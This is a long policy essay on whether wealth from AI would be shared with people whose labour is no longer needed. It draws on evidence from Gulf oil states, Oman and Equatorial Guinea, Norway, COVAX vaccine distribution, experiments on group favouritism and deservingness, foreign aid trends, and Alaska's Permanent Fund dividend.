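The 2024 figures below come from *Total population and percentage of nationals and non-nationals in GCC countries* (2026) and *Population employed in the private sector*, both published by GLMM, a research programme on Gulf migration. Qatar and the UAE don't publish how many of their residents are citizens, so their population shares are old figures from Emirates 24/7's *UAE, Qatar have highest expat ratio in GCC*.

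| | Kuwait | Qatar | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, 2024 | 4.9 million | 3.1 million | 11.3 million | 35.3 million |
| Foreign share of population | 68% | 87% (2011) | 84% (2011) | 44% |
| Foreign share of private-sector workers, 2024 | 95.8% | 99.4% | not published | 79.7% |
| Citizens in private-sector jobs, 2024 | 74,000 | 10,000 | not published | 2.4 million |

De Bel-Air's *National and Foreign Populations in GCC Countries* (2025) reports that these four countries, together with Bahrain and Oman, had 10.1% of the world's migrants in 2024, about twice their share in 1990. Foreign men hold about two thirds of all jobs in the six countries, and private households employ 17.4% of all workers, according to OER Live's *Number of workers in GCC countries increase from 2021 to 2025*. Kuwait has about 761,000 domestic workers, roughly one for every two citizens, though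 some work for foreign families.

The Gulf economies therefore need a lot of human work, but little of it from their own citizens. For a Kuwaiti family, migrants already do much of what machines might do later. The comparison is imperfect because employers have to pay migrants, and migrants can go home.

### A government job as a share of the oil

Gulf governments give their citizens free schooling and health care and have long kept fuel, power and water cheap. Their most distinctive way of sharing oil wealth is to give citizens government jobs. About 80% of working Kuwaitis had one at the end of 2025, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Private Sector Employs 96% Expatriates* (2026).

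Kuwaitis who want such a job join a central register, and the Civil Service Commission nominates people from it to ministries and agencies. In October 2026 it nominated 5,201 citizens for posts in 33 government bodies, as Al-Anba reported in *ترشيح 5201 مواطن لـ 33 جهة حكومية* (2026). A few weeks later Al-Anba reported another 882. The commission says it bases its nominations on approved staffing needs, but it is hard to know how many of the posts are needed to get the work done.

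In 2001, most Gulf governments employed more than 60% of working citizens, and the UAE's employed about 90%, according to Chan and colleagues. The newer regional figure of 83.5% in Oman Observer's *GCC workforce reaches 31.8 million* is probably too high, because it would leave fewer than a million working citizens outside government jobs, and GLMM counts 2.4 million Saudis in private firms alone.

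These jobs are the closest existing example of Amodei's suggestion that rich companies might keep paying people they no longer need. Many of the jobs are useful, such as those in schools and hospitals. But a government that only wanted to share money could send everyone a cheque, as Alaska does with part of its oil income. A job can also provide the latent benefits of work. It benefits the government too, because people may be less willing to criticise rulers who employ them.

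Foreign workers get a wage but little else. Migration Information Source, an online journal on migration policy, points out that Gulf governments still class them as temporary workers, whereas immigrants to Europe and North America can often become citizens. Foreign workers' right to stay in the Gulf usually depends on having a job, so a builder who loses his generally has to leave. Many come anyway, because the pay is better than at home.

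### Contented officials and waiting graduates

In Arab countries generally, public employees report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees, according to studies reviewed by Chan and colleagues, who attribute the difference to secure jobs, higher pay and lighter workloads. They see it as encouraging evidence that people can do well in jobs the state provides.

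The evidence shows only that people prefer a well-paid, secure and undemanding job to a worse one. To learn whether the job itself benefits them, researchers would have to compare these officials with citizens who received the same money without a job. Hussam and colleagues made a similar comparison in the refugee camp. Kuwaiti officials also have the kind of job that most of their fellow citizens have and many others want, unlike the participants in Gramatneusiedl's job guarantee.

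Youth unemployment in the region has historically been high. Chan and colleagues report that much of it is voluntary, because young citizens would rather wait for a government post than take a private job. For each of them, a year or two of waiting may be a good investment if the government job pays more for fewer hours and lasts for life.

Chan and colleagues offer no evidence of how these young people feel while they wait. Unlike the unemployed of Marienthal, they can expect a job eventually. But a graduate who spends his early twenties waiting learns little that a private employer would pay for, which makes him more dependent on the government job once he gets it.

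### When oil income falls

After the price of oil collapsed in 2014, Gulf governments tried to spend less on their citizens and move them into private-sector jobs. Chan and colleagues report that this met resistance. Many citizens would accept only high pay, and many needed further training. When governments cut subsidies on necessities, people protested, and the authorities often responded with more repression and tighter limits on speech and organising.

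In Saudi Arabia, the number of citizens in private jobs rose by 40% between 2015 and 2024, from 1.7 million to 2.4 million, according to GLMM. In Kuwait it rose only from 70,000 to 74,000, and in Qatar it fell slightly, from about 12,000 to 10,000. Saudi Arabia, with nearly 20 million citizens, could not give most of its workers comfortable posts forever, while Kuwait, with 1.6 million, could keep doing so for longer.

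Gulf governments are short of money again because war has disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route to the open sea for much of the region's oil. Alhurra's *بالأرقام.. هرمز يلقي بظلاله على موازنات الخليج* (2026) reports that Kuwait's deficit in the year to March 2026 was 7.14 billion dinars (about $23 billion), more than seven times the previous year's, and attributes it to lower oil income and higher spending. The deficit equals about $14,700 per citizen and 43% of the government's revenue, which Zawya's *Kuwait reports deficit of $23.09bln in FY 2025-2026, finance ministry says* put at 16.5 billion dinars. Saudi Arabia's 2026 deficit will be larger than forecast, according to AGSI's *Putting Recent Saudi Budget Data Under the Microscope*.

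Alhurra reported in *دول الخليج تشد الأحزمة* (2026) that by late August Qatar had cut the budgets of some government departments by up to 30%, but its neighbours had not followed. Kuwait was still handing out thousands of government jobs in October. Rulers evidently find it hard to stop sharing wealth in this way, at least while they have savings to draw on.

### Why a government might stop caring

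Many writers on AI fear that governments will neglect people whose work they do not need. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states now depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the legal system. A government funded by taxes gains when its people are healthy and educated, and one that relies on soldiers has to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI generated the revenue and did the policing, both reasons to look after people would weaken. Elections could continue even as people's votes came to matter less.

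Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power by voting or revolting. Countries rich in resources often do worse by their citizens than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A ruler with an oil field gets no more oil by building schools, so he has less reason to build them.

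Drago and Laine argue that replacing labour with AI would put every government in that ruler's position. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and its owners have some reason to prepare their people for that day. They answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers by saying that nobody would have a reason to fund the school. They also worry that a government that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income might fall behind one that let its companies keep the money.

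Laine had been less gloomy about poverty in an earlier essay, which the two later reworked for *The Intelligence Curse*. He accepted that governments might well pay a basic income and that nobody need go hungry. He worried more about ordinary people losing influence. Since the Industrial Revolution, he argued, states have needed skilled workers and inventive scientists to compete with one another, so what was good for the state was unusually often good for its people. People could also strike. If AI took away these advantages, even a comfortable population would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines, and families that were rich when AI arrived might keep their position permanently.

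Carvalho (2025) describes the same break between classes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. Owners of capital have always depended on workers. If AI ended that dependence, owners would have no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson applies the point to individuals in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025). She argues that being paid for a skill makes people more secure, partly because someone then depends on them. People who live on government payments lack that protection, and a government that ran short of money could stop paying them. She thinks cutting people off from the economy makes them expendable, "at least in the eyes of tyrants". She would rather raise the minimum wage, which would help as long as employers still wanted to hire.

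### What the Gulf does to the argument

The prediction that citizens will end up poor if their labour isn't needed is wrong about the Gulf. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, greatly exaggerates in claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman has had one of the fastest declines in child deaths in the world.

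Laine's earlier prediction that people would have comfort without influence fits the Gulf much better. Its citizens live well, but when governments cut their subsidies after 2014, they could not vote the cuts down. Refusing to work would have given them little leverage, because the state could hire others to do most of it.

The foreign workers are a more awkward case for the argument. The Gulf needs their work far more than it needs its citizens' work, yet they get a smaller share of the wealth. Bryson's point helps explain why. Kuwait depends on foreign builders as a group, but hardly anyone depends on a particular builder, because his employer can replace him with another from abroad. He also cannot vote. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need without ruining themselves, and a foreign builder who goes on strike may have to leave the country.

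Besides group loyalty, citizens have a strong financial reason not to share oil income with foreigners. If Kuwait divided its oil income equally among all residents, each citizen would get less than a third of what they would get if only citizens shared it. In Saudi Arabia, each would get a little over half. The more foreigners there are, the more each citizen would lose by including them.

AI could take away even the wages that foreign workers earn in the Gulf. Laine expects rich countries to admit fewer immigrants once they no longer need workers, and the Gulf states have admitted migrants almost entirely for their labour. Kuwait's foreign workers might lose their livelihoods to machines that could build towers and clean houses, while its citizens would lose little.

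### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Gulf rulers shared their wealth with citizens whose labour they hardly needed, but some other oil rulers have not. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, a small country on the west coast of Africa. Both were desperately poor around 1970, and each had one autocrat in power for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year.

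| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

The comparison somewhat favours Oman, which began exporting oil in the 1960s, while Equatorial Guinea became a large producer only in the 1990s. But Oman made quick early progress, going from three schools in 1970 to 68 in 1973. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's small circle controls the oil money, and most people are still very poor.

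Oil alone did not make Oman's rulers generous either. Sultan Said, who ruled when the country struck oil, refused to share the wealth. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools would lead to revolt, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

A revolt began anyway in 1965 in the southern region of Dhofar, where rebels complained that Oman stayed poor while its neighbours grew rich. By 1968 the movement was openly Marxist and wanted to overthrow monarchies across the Gulf. When a second group attacked the army in the north in 1970, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. Within days Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies. Government spending more than doubled by 1971, and the number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year. British records show that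 Qaboos saw development as a way to prevent revolution.

Eibl and Hertog argue from this that oil rulers share wealth when a mass movement threatens to take over the state. Oil money lets a ruler pay for both clinics and soldiers, when other rulers may have to choose between them. Money is less effective against separatists, who want their own country, so the theory predicts that separatist threats lead to no lasting increase in sharing.

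They tested this on countries around the world. They compared oil-rich countries that faced a movement to take over the state with a weighted mix of countries that had developed in the same way beforehand but faced no such movement. Over the next fifteen years, secondary school enrolment in the threatened oil states became about 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, and access to education and health care became more equal. They found no systematic improvement in oil-poor countries, or in oil-rich countries with separatist movements.

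The study's result holds for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones, although there were few of those. British advisers had unusual influence in Oman, and rivalry within the royal family may have shaped what Qaboos did. The theory implies that Obiang faced no comparable movement, but Eibl and Hertog did not examine Equatorial Guinea as they did Oman. They also could not test whether oil rulers who feel safe share less than rulers without oil.

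Even so, the Omani records are hard to explain in any other way, and they make the Gulf's generosity look much less like kindness. Rulers also used force. Qaboos still spent 45% of his budget on defence and security in 1975, and repression rose after such movements in all the groups of countries that Eibl and Hertog studied. Carvalho says governments in industrial countries similarly built the welfare state to stave off socialist revolution. If he is right, people there gained a share partly because governments feared what they might do, and partly because their work was valuable.

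### Would fear still work?

Drago and Laine give three reasons why the Omani case should not reassure anyone about AI. Rulers who share out of fear still have no economic reason to care about their people. They could return to repression once the danger has passed. AI could also make revolt hopeless by letting governments watch everyone and send drones against crowds, which would leave rulers with little to fear.

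History so far counts against the second point. Oman's left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, and the government still provides generous services half a century later. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes last because cutting them would give opponents a cause to rally around. The protests after 2014 support that explanation, although the repression that followed supports Drago and Laine's argument.

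The third point is much harder to answer. If rulers maintain welfare because they fear the reaction to cuts, they may cut it once they no longer have that fear. Even Said had to worry about his son and his army, but a ruler with obedient machines might need neither soldiers nor the approval of the people he supports. The oil states offer no evidence of what would happen then, because they all still rely on human soldiers and police.

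### Norway

Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. It pays its oil income into a public wealth fund, which invests abroad, and aims to spend only the fund's expected yearly return, now estimated at 3%. Parliament spends this money through the ordinary budget rather than sending people a dividend. Drago and Laine put the fund at more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person.

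Drago and Laine attribute this success to Norway having had good government before it found oil. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a press that watched the government closely. They also cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

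Norway is therefore good evidence that voters can control a windfall, but weaker evidence that they could do so if nobody needed their work. Norwegians kept working, and the state still relies on their work because oil provides only about 30% of its revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the government neglected schools, it would soon have fewer engineers to tax. We therefore can't tell from Norway how well the vote alone would protect people.

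### Votes without work

Some groups that vote but do little paid work still keep a large share of their country's wealth. Pensioners in rich democracies produce little for the market, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Israel's ultra-Orthodox parties have won money and draft exemptions for men who do not work, because other parties need their seats. But pensioners have usually paid in for decades, and workers' taxes support both groups. If no voters worked, they would have to rely on companies or the state to keep paying them.

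A vote also protects people only while those in power respect it. In May 2024 the emir of Kuwait dissolved the country's parliament, the strongest in the Gulf, and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept their government jobs, which suggests that the sharing of oil wealth did not depend on the vote alone. But since 2024 the government has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, who can lose the benefits that go with it.

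Political conditions at the time the oil money arrived explain much of the difference between these countries. Norwegians controlled their state before they found oil. Gulf rulers became rich while revolutionaries were bringing down other Arab monarchies, and they could afford to buy peace because they had few citizens. Obiang had already ruled for more than fifteen years when large-scale oil production began, and no movement forced him to share the money. Laine therefore thinks people should secure guarantees while governments still need them. By his figure, only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy, so most people would have to win those guarantees from rulers they cannot vote out.

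## Covid vaccines in 2021 and the limits of sharing with outsiders

People abroad have even less influence over a rich state than its own citizens do, because they can't vote there or threaten a revolt. Covid vaccines are a recent test of how much rich states share with outsiders. In 2021 a few companies made vaccines that nearly every country wanted at once, and almost every government had joined a scheme to share them fairly.

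### Who got the doses

In April 2020, the vaccine alliance Gavi, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the research funder CEPI launched COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines for the whole world. It would offer every country enough for 20% of its people before any country got more. Donors would pay for the vaccines for 92 poorer countries. The target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

Rich countries also bought their own vaccines, on a larger scale than COVAX's designers had expected. By August 2020, the United States had secured rights to 800 million doses from at least six developers, according to *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*, an evaluation that Gavi commissioned (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023). COVAX had a contract with one manufacturer at the time. Britain ordered more than five doses per person. Ordering extra doses was a reasonable precaution when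 nobody knew which vaccines would work, but it tied up much of the early supply.

COVAX expected 64% of its doses for the first five months of 2021 to come from the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. Gavi had paid the institute $300 million in advance, partly to build capacity for poorer countries. India halted vaccine exports in April, during a deadly second wave of infections, and most of what the institute made that year went to Indians.

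In September COVAX cut its forecast for the year to about 1.4 billion doses, as Paton (2021) reported in *Global COVID vaccine program Covax falls short of its distribution target*. COVAX delivered 957 million. The 92 poorer countries got 833 million of those doses, not far below the 950 million planned for them, but most arrived in the last few months of the year.

The table combines figures from *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* for April 2021, *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity* for the end of 2021, and *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* for October 2022. The country groups and measures differ somewhat between rows.

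| Date | Vaccinated in richer countries | Vaccinated in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | About 1 person in 4 | Fewer than 1 person in 500 |
| End of 2021 | 75–80% | Under 10% |
| October 2022 | 77% | 50% |

This was quick by historical standards. Poor countries have typically waited years for new vaccines, whereas COVAX's first deliveries came within about two months of the first vaccinations in rich countries. But a delay of months matters a great deal in a pandemic. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million Covid deaths in their first year.

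### How much of the gap was group loyalty?

Much of the delay came from the order in which countries signed contracts. *Financing Vaccine Equity* (Agarwal and Reed, 2022) compares signing and delivery dates for 367 contracts between governments and manufacturers. Among contracts signed in 2021, each month's delay in signing put off the first delivery by about 0.82 months. Low-income countries signed five months later than rich ones on average, which accounts for about 4.1 months of waiting. They waited another 1.45 months that neither the signing date nor the choice of vaccine explains, perhaps because of export restrictions. Late signing therefore explains about three quarters of the total delay, or 60% in a simpler version of the calculation.

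These figures come from countries that bought for themselves, and very few low-income countries did. They also don't show why poorer countries ordered late. Agarwal and Reed suggest that these countries had little bargaining power, found borrowing expensive and may have expected free doses later. Development banks would not lend for vaccines that regulators had not yet approved. COVAX could in principle order early, but by December 2020 it had raised only $2 billion of the more than $10 billion it eventually received.

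Rich governments could have given that money sooner, so a late order may reflect their priorities. But the money may not have been enough. Some people at COVAX told Cooper and colleagues that a lack of cash never held up a finished deal, while others insisted that it had. The evaluators doubt that COVAX could have outbid rich countries anyway. Manufacturers also had a commercial reason to serve rich customers first, though none has admitted doing so. Pfizer, for example, charged rich customers about $21 a dose and COVAX less than $7.

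Getting vaccines to people was another problem. By the end of 2021, COVAX had delivered enough doses to give 22% of people in low-income countries a first dose, but only 9% had received one from any source. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, some deliveries needed several flights because the roads were bad. In Senegal, rumours spread that the vaccines were inferior or part of a plan to reduce Africa's population. Delay added to the problem, because COVAX's doses reached Senegal after demand had fallen.

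When supply stopped being the constraint in 2022, coverage rose but did not catch up. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) found that the share of people in the 92 countries who had completed an initial course rose from 28% in January to 52% in November.

Group loyalty therefore explains the first half of 2021 much better than it explains the gap that remained a year later. The export ban is the clearest example of that loyalty, and the country that imposed it was not rich. Cooper and colleagues conclude that COVAX's designers underestimated "the extent to which countries serve their own populations first".

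Rich countries could probably have shared more vaccine doses without many more deaths at home. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* simulated wider sharing of doses, for example after countries had offered them to everyone over 65 at home. In the simulations, deaths in poorer countries fell substantially, with only limited increases in some donor countries. The donors would have had to keep restrictions in place for longer.

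### Favouring one's own group

Laboratory experiments show that even a trivial grouping can make people favour their own side. Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided schoolboys in Bristol into two groups, supposedly by which of two abstract painters they preferred but really at random. No boy knew who else was in his group. Each then divided small sums of money between two other boys, one from each group, and kept nothing himself.

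Most boys favoured their own group, and some would let it have less to widen its lead. One set of options ranged from 7 points for a boy in their own group and 1 for a boy in the other group, to 19 for their own and 25 for the other. Many boys chose options well below the top, which gave their own group fewer points than it could have had but kept it level or ahead.

Such favouritism is common but not overwhelming. Daniel Balliet and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 212 results found that people cooperated about a third of a standard deviation more with members of their own group.

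Many people put a stranger's need for a vaccine above nationality. *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South* describes an experiment with about 6,000 people in six European countries. Participants repeatedly chose which of two people should get a vaccine first, given each person's age, risk of dying, job and whether they lived in a rich or a poor country. In all six countries, participants favoured those at high risk, whether they lived in a rich or a poor country. When the candidates were otherwise alike, the French, Italians, Spaniards and Swedes tended to pick the one from the poor country, while Germans tended to pick their compatriot.

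Even Germans were fairly generous in other surveys. In *Public support for global vaccine sharing in the COVID-19 pandemic*, 57% gave an older Indian woman at least as much priority as a German woman. In autumn 2021, 48% wanted to send available doses to poorer countries and 33% preferred to use them as boosters at home, according to *Correlates of support for international vaccine solidarity during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

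Americans were less willing to share vaccines earlier that year. In April, 67% said their country should make sure it had enough vaccine even if people in developing countries had to wait longer, according to *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*. The gap may reflect a national difference, but timing could matter too, since many Americans were still waiting for a first dose in April, whereas the Germans were deciding about a third.

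### Lazy or unlucky

Within a country, people decide whom to help partly by judging whether the person is to blame for being in need. The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen calls this the deservingness heuristic. In *Social Welfare as Small-Scale Help* (2012), he argues that people judge a national welfare programme much as their ancestors judged a neighbour who asked for food. They want to help someone who is unlucky and trying to get by, but resent someone who is lazy. Using national surveys from countries with different political traditions, he found that people in each sort welfare recipients this way.

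Specific information can outweigh those traditions. In a 2014 experiment, Lene Aarøe and Petersen described a welfare recipient to Danes and Americans. Danes were more supportive than Americans when the description gave no details about the man's efforts. When a sentence or two made clear that he was lazy, or that he was unlucky, the two groups largely agreed.

People also apply the rule to their own money. In the experiment behind *Deservingness heuristics drive redistributive choices, but weights on recipient effort vary*, participants could give money they had earned to someone whose income and effort the researchers varied. When participants could see clearly how hard the recipient had tried, most gave more to those who needed it more and had tried harder, though some cared about effort much more than others did.

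People also sympathize with those who suffer a sudden loss. *Need, Compassion, and Support for Social Welfare* reports four studies in which acute misfortune, such as losing a job, raised compassion and support for welfare independently of how poor the person was. A lawyer who has just lost her job to AI might therefore get more sympathy than her cleaner, who was always poor.

In *Fairness Across the World* (2025), the largest study of when people accept inequality, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries whether to redistribute real money between two others who had done a task. The study varied whether luck or merit had caused the inequality and whether redistributing would cost anything, and the cause affected people's decisions much more than the cost. An earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden in the United States and Norway had the same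 result, although Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations.

However, the view that merit justifies inequality and luck does not was most common in Western countries. Elsewhere, many people either accepted inequality from both causes or rejected it from both. If a few people became enormously rich because they happened to own AI shares, many Westerners would probably think it fair to share that money, but we can't assume that everyone would.

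### When the jobs go

Experiments have not shown that warning people about automation changes their politics. Baobao Zhang ran three survey experiments on American workers for *No Rage Against the Machines*. The information she gave them persuaded them that automation threatened American jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

A warning is much weaker than a lost job, and Zhang did this work before chatbots could do office tasks. The 2026 survey by Jacobs is more recent but does not show cause and effect. Workers who cared most about pay supported redistribution most strongly, but they were also the most eager to dismantle existing political institutions, so people who support sharing do not always trust the governments that would do it.

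Mass joblessness would give people better reasons to share within their own country than a warning does. If machines could do nearly everyone's work, voters could hardly blame the unemployed for not trying, and most voters would be unemployed themselves, so both sympathy and self-interest would favour sharing.

Petersen's rule also rewards effort, which people without jobs would have no easy way to show. They might look for other signs of it, such as volunteering, looking after relatives or serving in the army. The quarrel over draft exemptions in Israel shows how bitter an argument about who contributes can become. I think the rule would favour sharing at first, when nearly everyone had recently lost a job, but would do so less reliably once a generation had grown up without jobs.

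### Foreigners and foreign aid

The leading AI companies are American and Chinese, and nearly four fifths of humanity lives in other countries. A garment worker in Dhaka who lost her job to a machine would be as blameless as a laid-off accountant in Ohio, but she could not vote for an American government that promised to tax the companies and send her a share. Chinese citizens could not vote their government out, but that government would still have more reason to fear their anger than the garment worker's.

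Voters in rich countries say they would share with people in poorer countries. Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, surveyed 12,001 people in eleven countries. Among those who were not indifferent, 81% supported a 2% tax on billionaires' wealth, and at least 70% wanted developed countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid. About 64% backed an income tax on the world's richest 3% that would move 5% of world income to reducing poverty in poorer countries. When respondents designed their own global redistribution, nearly half chose one that would make them poorer.

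Survey respondents give up nothing by giving generous answers, so Fabre tested their generosity in several ways. Before they knew what the survey was about, respondents divided the revenue of a global wealth tax among five uses. On average they gave 17.5% to public services in low-income countries, slightly less than the 20% an equal split would give. They also chose between political programmes made up of random policies. Adding a tax on millionaires that sent 30% of its revenue to low-income countries made a programme 4 percentage points more likely to win, while cutting aid made it 4 points less likely.

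An earlier study, *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (2025), by Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, found that three quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported a worldwide carbon price with equal payments to everyone, even though they understood it would cost them money. The lower American figure matters because so many AI companies are in the United States.

Governments have done nearly the opposite. In 2025, the year of Fabre's survey, aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% after inflation, the largest annual drop on record, according to the OECD (2026). It came to $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their national income, down from 0.34% the year before. IISD's *ODA in Historic Decline* reports that American aid fell by 56.9% and accounted for three quarters of the drop. The OECD projected a further fall of 5.8% in 2026.

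Fabre's explanation is that people approve of global redistribution but seldom think about it. When he asked open questions about what worried them, they mostly wrote about the cost of living, and hardly anyone named global inequality as a neglected issue. They also underestimated their compatriots' support for a global climate scheme by 16 percentage points. A politician who cuts aid therefore risks losing few votes.

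The same explanation would fit the vaccines. When a researcher asks about an Indian woman, the respondent has to think about her, and many people then treat her fairly. A health minister in early 2021 heard every day from voters who wanted an appointment but never heard from her. If this is right, outsiders lose out more because nobody has to answer to them than because voters are hostile to them. Gulf citizens can likewise leave their migrant workers out of the oil money without disliking them.

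### Would abundance make generosity cheap?

An optimist could reply that all these people were sharing something scarce. Fabre calculates that 1% of rich countries' output equals 60% of the national income of low-income countries after adjusting for prices, or 153% without the adjustment. Suppose AI made rich countries ten times richer and they became no more generous, still giving 0.26% of their output. Their aid would equal 2.6% of what they produce today. If all of it went to the 625 million people in low-income countries, it would be worth roughly one and a half times those countries' present national income, even on the lower estimate.

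The later history of COVAX supports this. Rich countries became willing to donate doses once they had more than their people needed or wanted, and donations made up about half of what COVAX delivered in 2021. The donations often came late, and some doses arrived so close to their expiry date that countries refused them. By early 2022 COVAX had access to up to 4 billion doses, and it soon had too many.

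Foreign aid is less encouraging. In the early 1960s the main donors gave about 0.5% of their national income. They now give a smaller share, though they are several times richer per person. The Cold War and the end of empire gave them political reasons to be generous in the 1960s, so growing wealth may not be the cause of the decline. Still, growth has not raised the share, and the optimist's calculation holds only if the share doesn't fall much further. The Windfall Clause proposes that companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, but governments have made no comparable promise.

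Abundance would also have to reach the things that countries compete for. AI could make medical advice or school lessons as plentiful as vaccines were in 2022, and letting the whole world use them would cost almost nothing. Computer chips, electricity, minerals and land might remain scarce, as vaccines were in early 2021, with rich buyers placing their orders first.

Military power could be even harder to share. A government that feared a rival's AI would not see its own computing power as surplus, however much it had, because it would want to keep its lead. Tajfel's schoolboys had far less at stake, and many of them still accepted less for their own group to keep the other group from overtaking it.

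## Alaska's oil dividend and proposals to pay people from AI profits

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly share of the investment income from the oil revenue it has saved. AI companies and their leaders now propose similar payments on a far larger scale, funded by AI profits. Alaska has the longest record of how a universal payment affects employment and how voters and politicians influence the payment.

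### How the fund works

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for drilling rights on its North Slope, and legislators soon spent it. In response, voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the state may invest but not spend. Legislators later raised the share to 50% for newer leases. The fund began with $734,000 and was worth $91.9 billion in June 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). That is about $124,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 people.

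The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC), which manages the money, divides it into two accounts. The principal holds the royalties. Rent and profits from share sales go into an earnings reserve, which legislators can spend by a simple majority. Since 2018 a state law has limited how much they may take. The limit is now 5% a year of the fund's average value over five years. APFC's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* puts the average for 2021 to 2025 at $79.9 billion, so legislators could take $4.0 billion in the budget year that began in July 2026. Averaging reduces the effect of a crash on the budget, because a 20% fall in one of the five years lowers the limit by only about 4%.

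Oil now adds little to the fund, which gets most of its money from investment returns. The fund provides about two thirds of the state's general revenue, and Alaska has no income tax or statewide sales tax.

Legislators are also supposed to move some earnings into the principal each year to make up for inflation. The fund earned a record $8.2 billion in the year to June 2026, but legislators moved nothing for the second year running, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). The reserve could run short after a few bad years, even with plenty of money in the principal. APFC's *Understanding the Fund* recommends a constitutional amendment that would merge the accounts and cap what legislators can take from the combined fund.

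Anyone who has lived in Alaska for at least a year can usually claim the dividend, including foreigners with permanent residence. Legislators first planned to favour long-term residents by paying $50 for each year a person had lived there since statehood in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck that plan down in 1982, which is why newcomers receive the same amount as everyone else.

### The effect on work

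*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) estimates the dividend's effect on employment by comparing Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before 1982. This average represents how Alaska would have fared without the dividend. Jones and Marinescu then repeated the exercise for every other state, none of which had a dividend, to see how large a gap could arise by chance.

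Employment in Alaska was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the stand-in, effectively no difference. The share of people working part-time was 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, higher. Some full-time workers may have cut their hours, or people who would not otherwise have worked may have taken part-time jobs.

Jones and Marinescu think two effects roughly cancelled out. Evidence from Swedish lottery winners suggests that the extra income alone would have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans spend their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff, and research on local spending suggests this would raise employment by about 1.0 percentage point. The remaining difference could be due to chance, or to local spending having a larger effect than usual.

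The average family also received only about $3,900 a year, which few people could live on. Alaska's dependence on oil makes it hard to find similar states to compare it with. In a 2017 survey, 55% of Alaskans thought the dividend had no effect on people's work, 21% thought it encouraged work and 16% thought it discouraged it. Like the basic income trials, Alaska provides good evidence that a modest payment does not make people idle, but almost no evidence about the effects of a payment that replaces a wage.

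### Dividends against schools

The dividend has been popular from the start. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. Legislators left the formula alone until oil prices collapsed. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the payment depends on a yearly decision by legislators and the governor.

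Alaska's dividend formula is still law, but legislators have ignored it for years and now choose a figure during budget negotiations. Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018) shows that the formula starts with 21% of the fund's income over the past five years, slightly more than an average year's income. Half of that is meant for dividends. In 2024 the state senate wanted to give about a quarter of the available money to dividends and the rest to services, according to The Alaska Current's *Alaska House passes operating budget* (2024).

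Politicians still win votes by promising larger dividends, but Alaskans evidently want the state university funded too. Mike Dunleavy became governor in 2018 after campaigning for much larger payments. The next year he vetoed about $130 million of the university's funding, and opponents started a campaign to recall him.

The same dispute arose in 2026, when Dunleavy asked for a dividend under the full formula, about $3,800 per person. KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reports that a dividend of that size reached the House floor in April and would have required nearly $1.5 billion from the state's main savings account. Three Republicans joined the majority to remove it. One of them, Jeremy Bynum, said he had spent his career making sure "that the numbers match".

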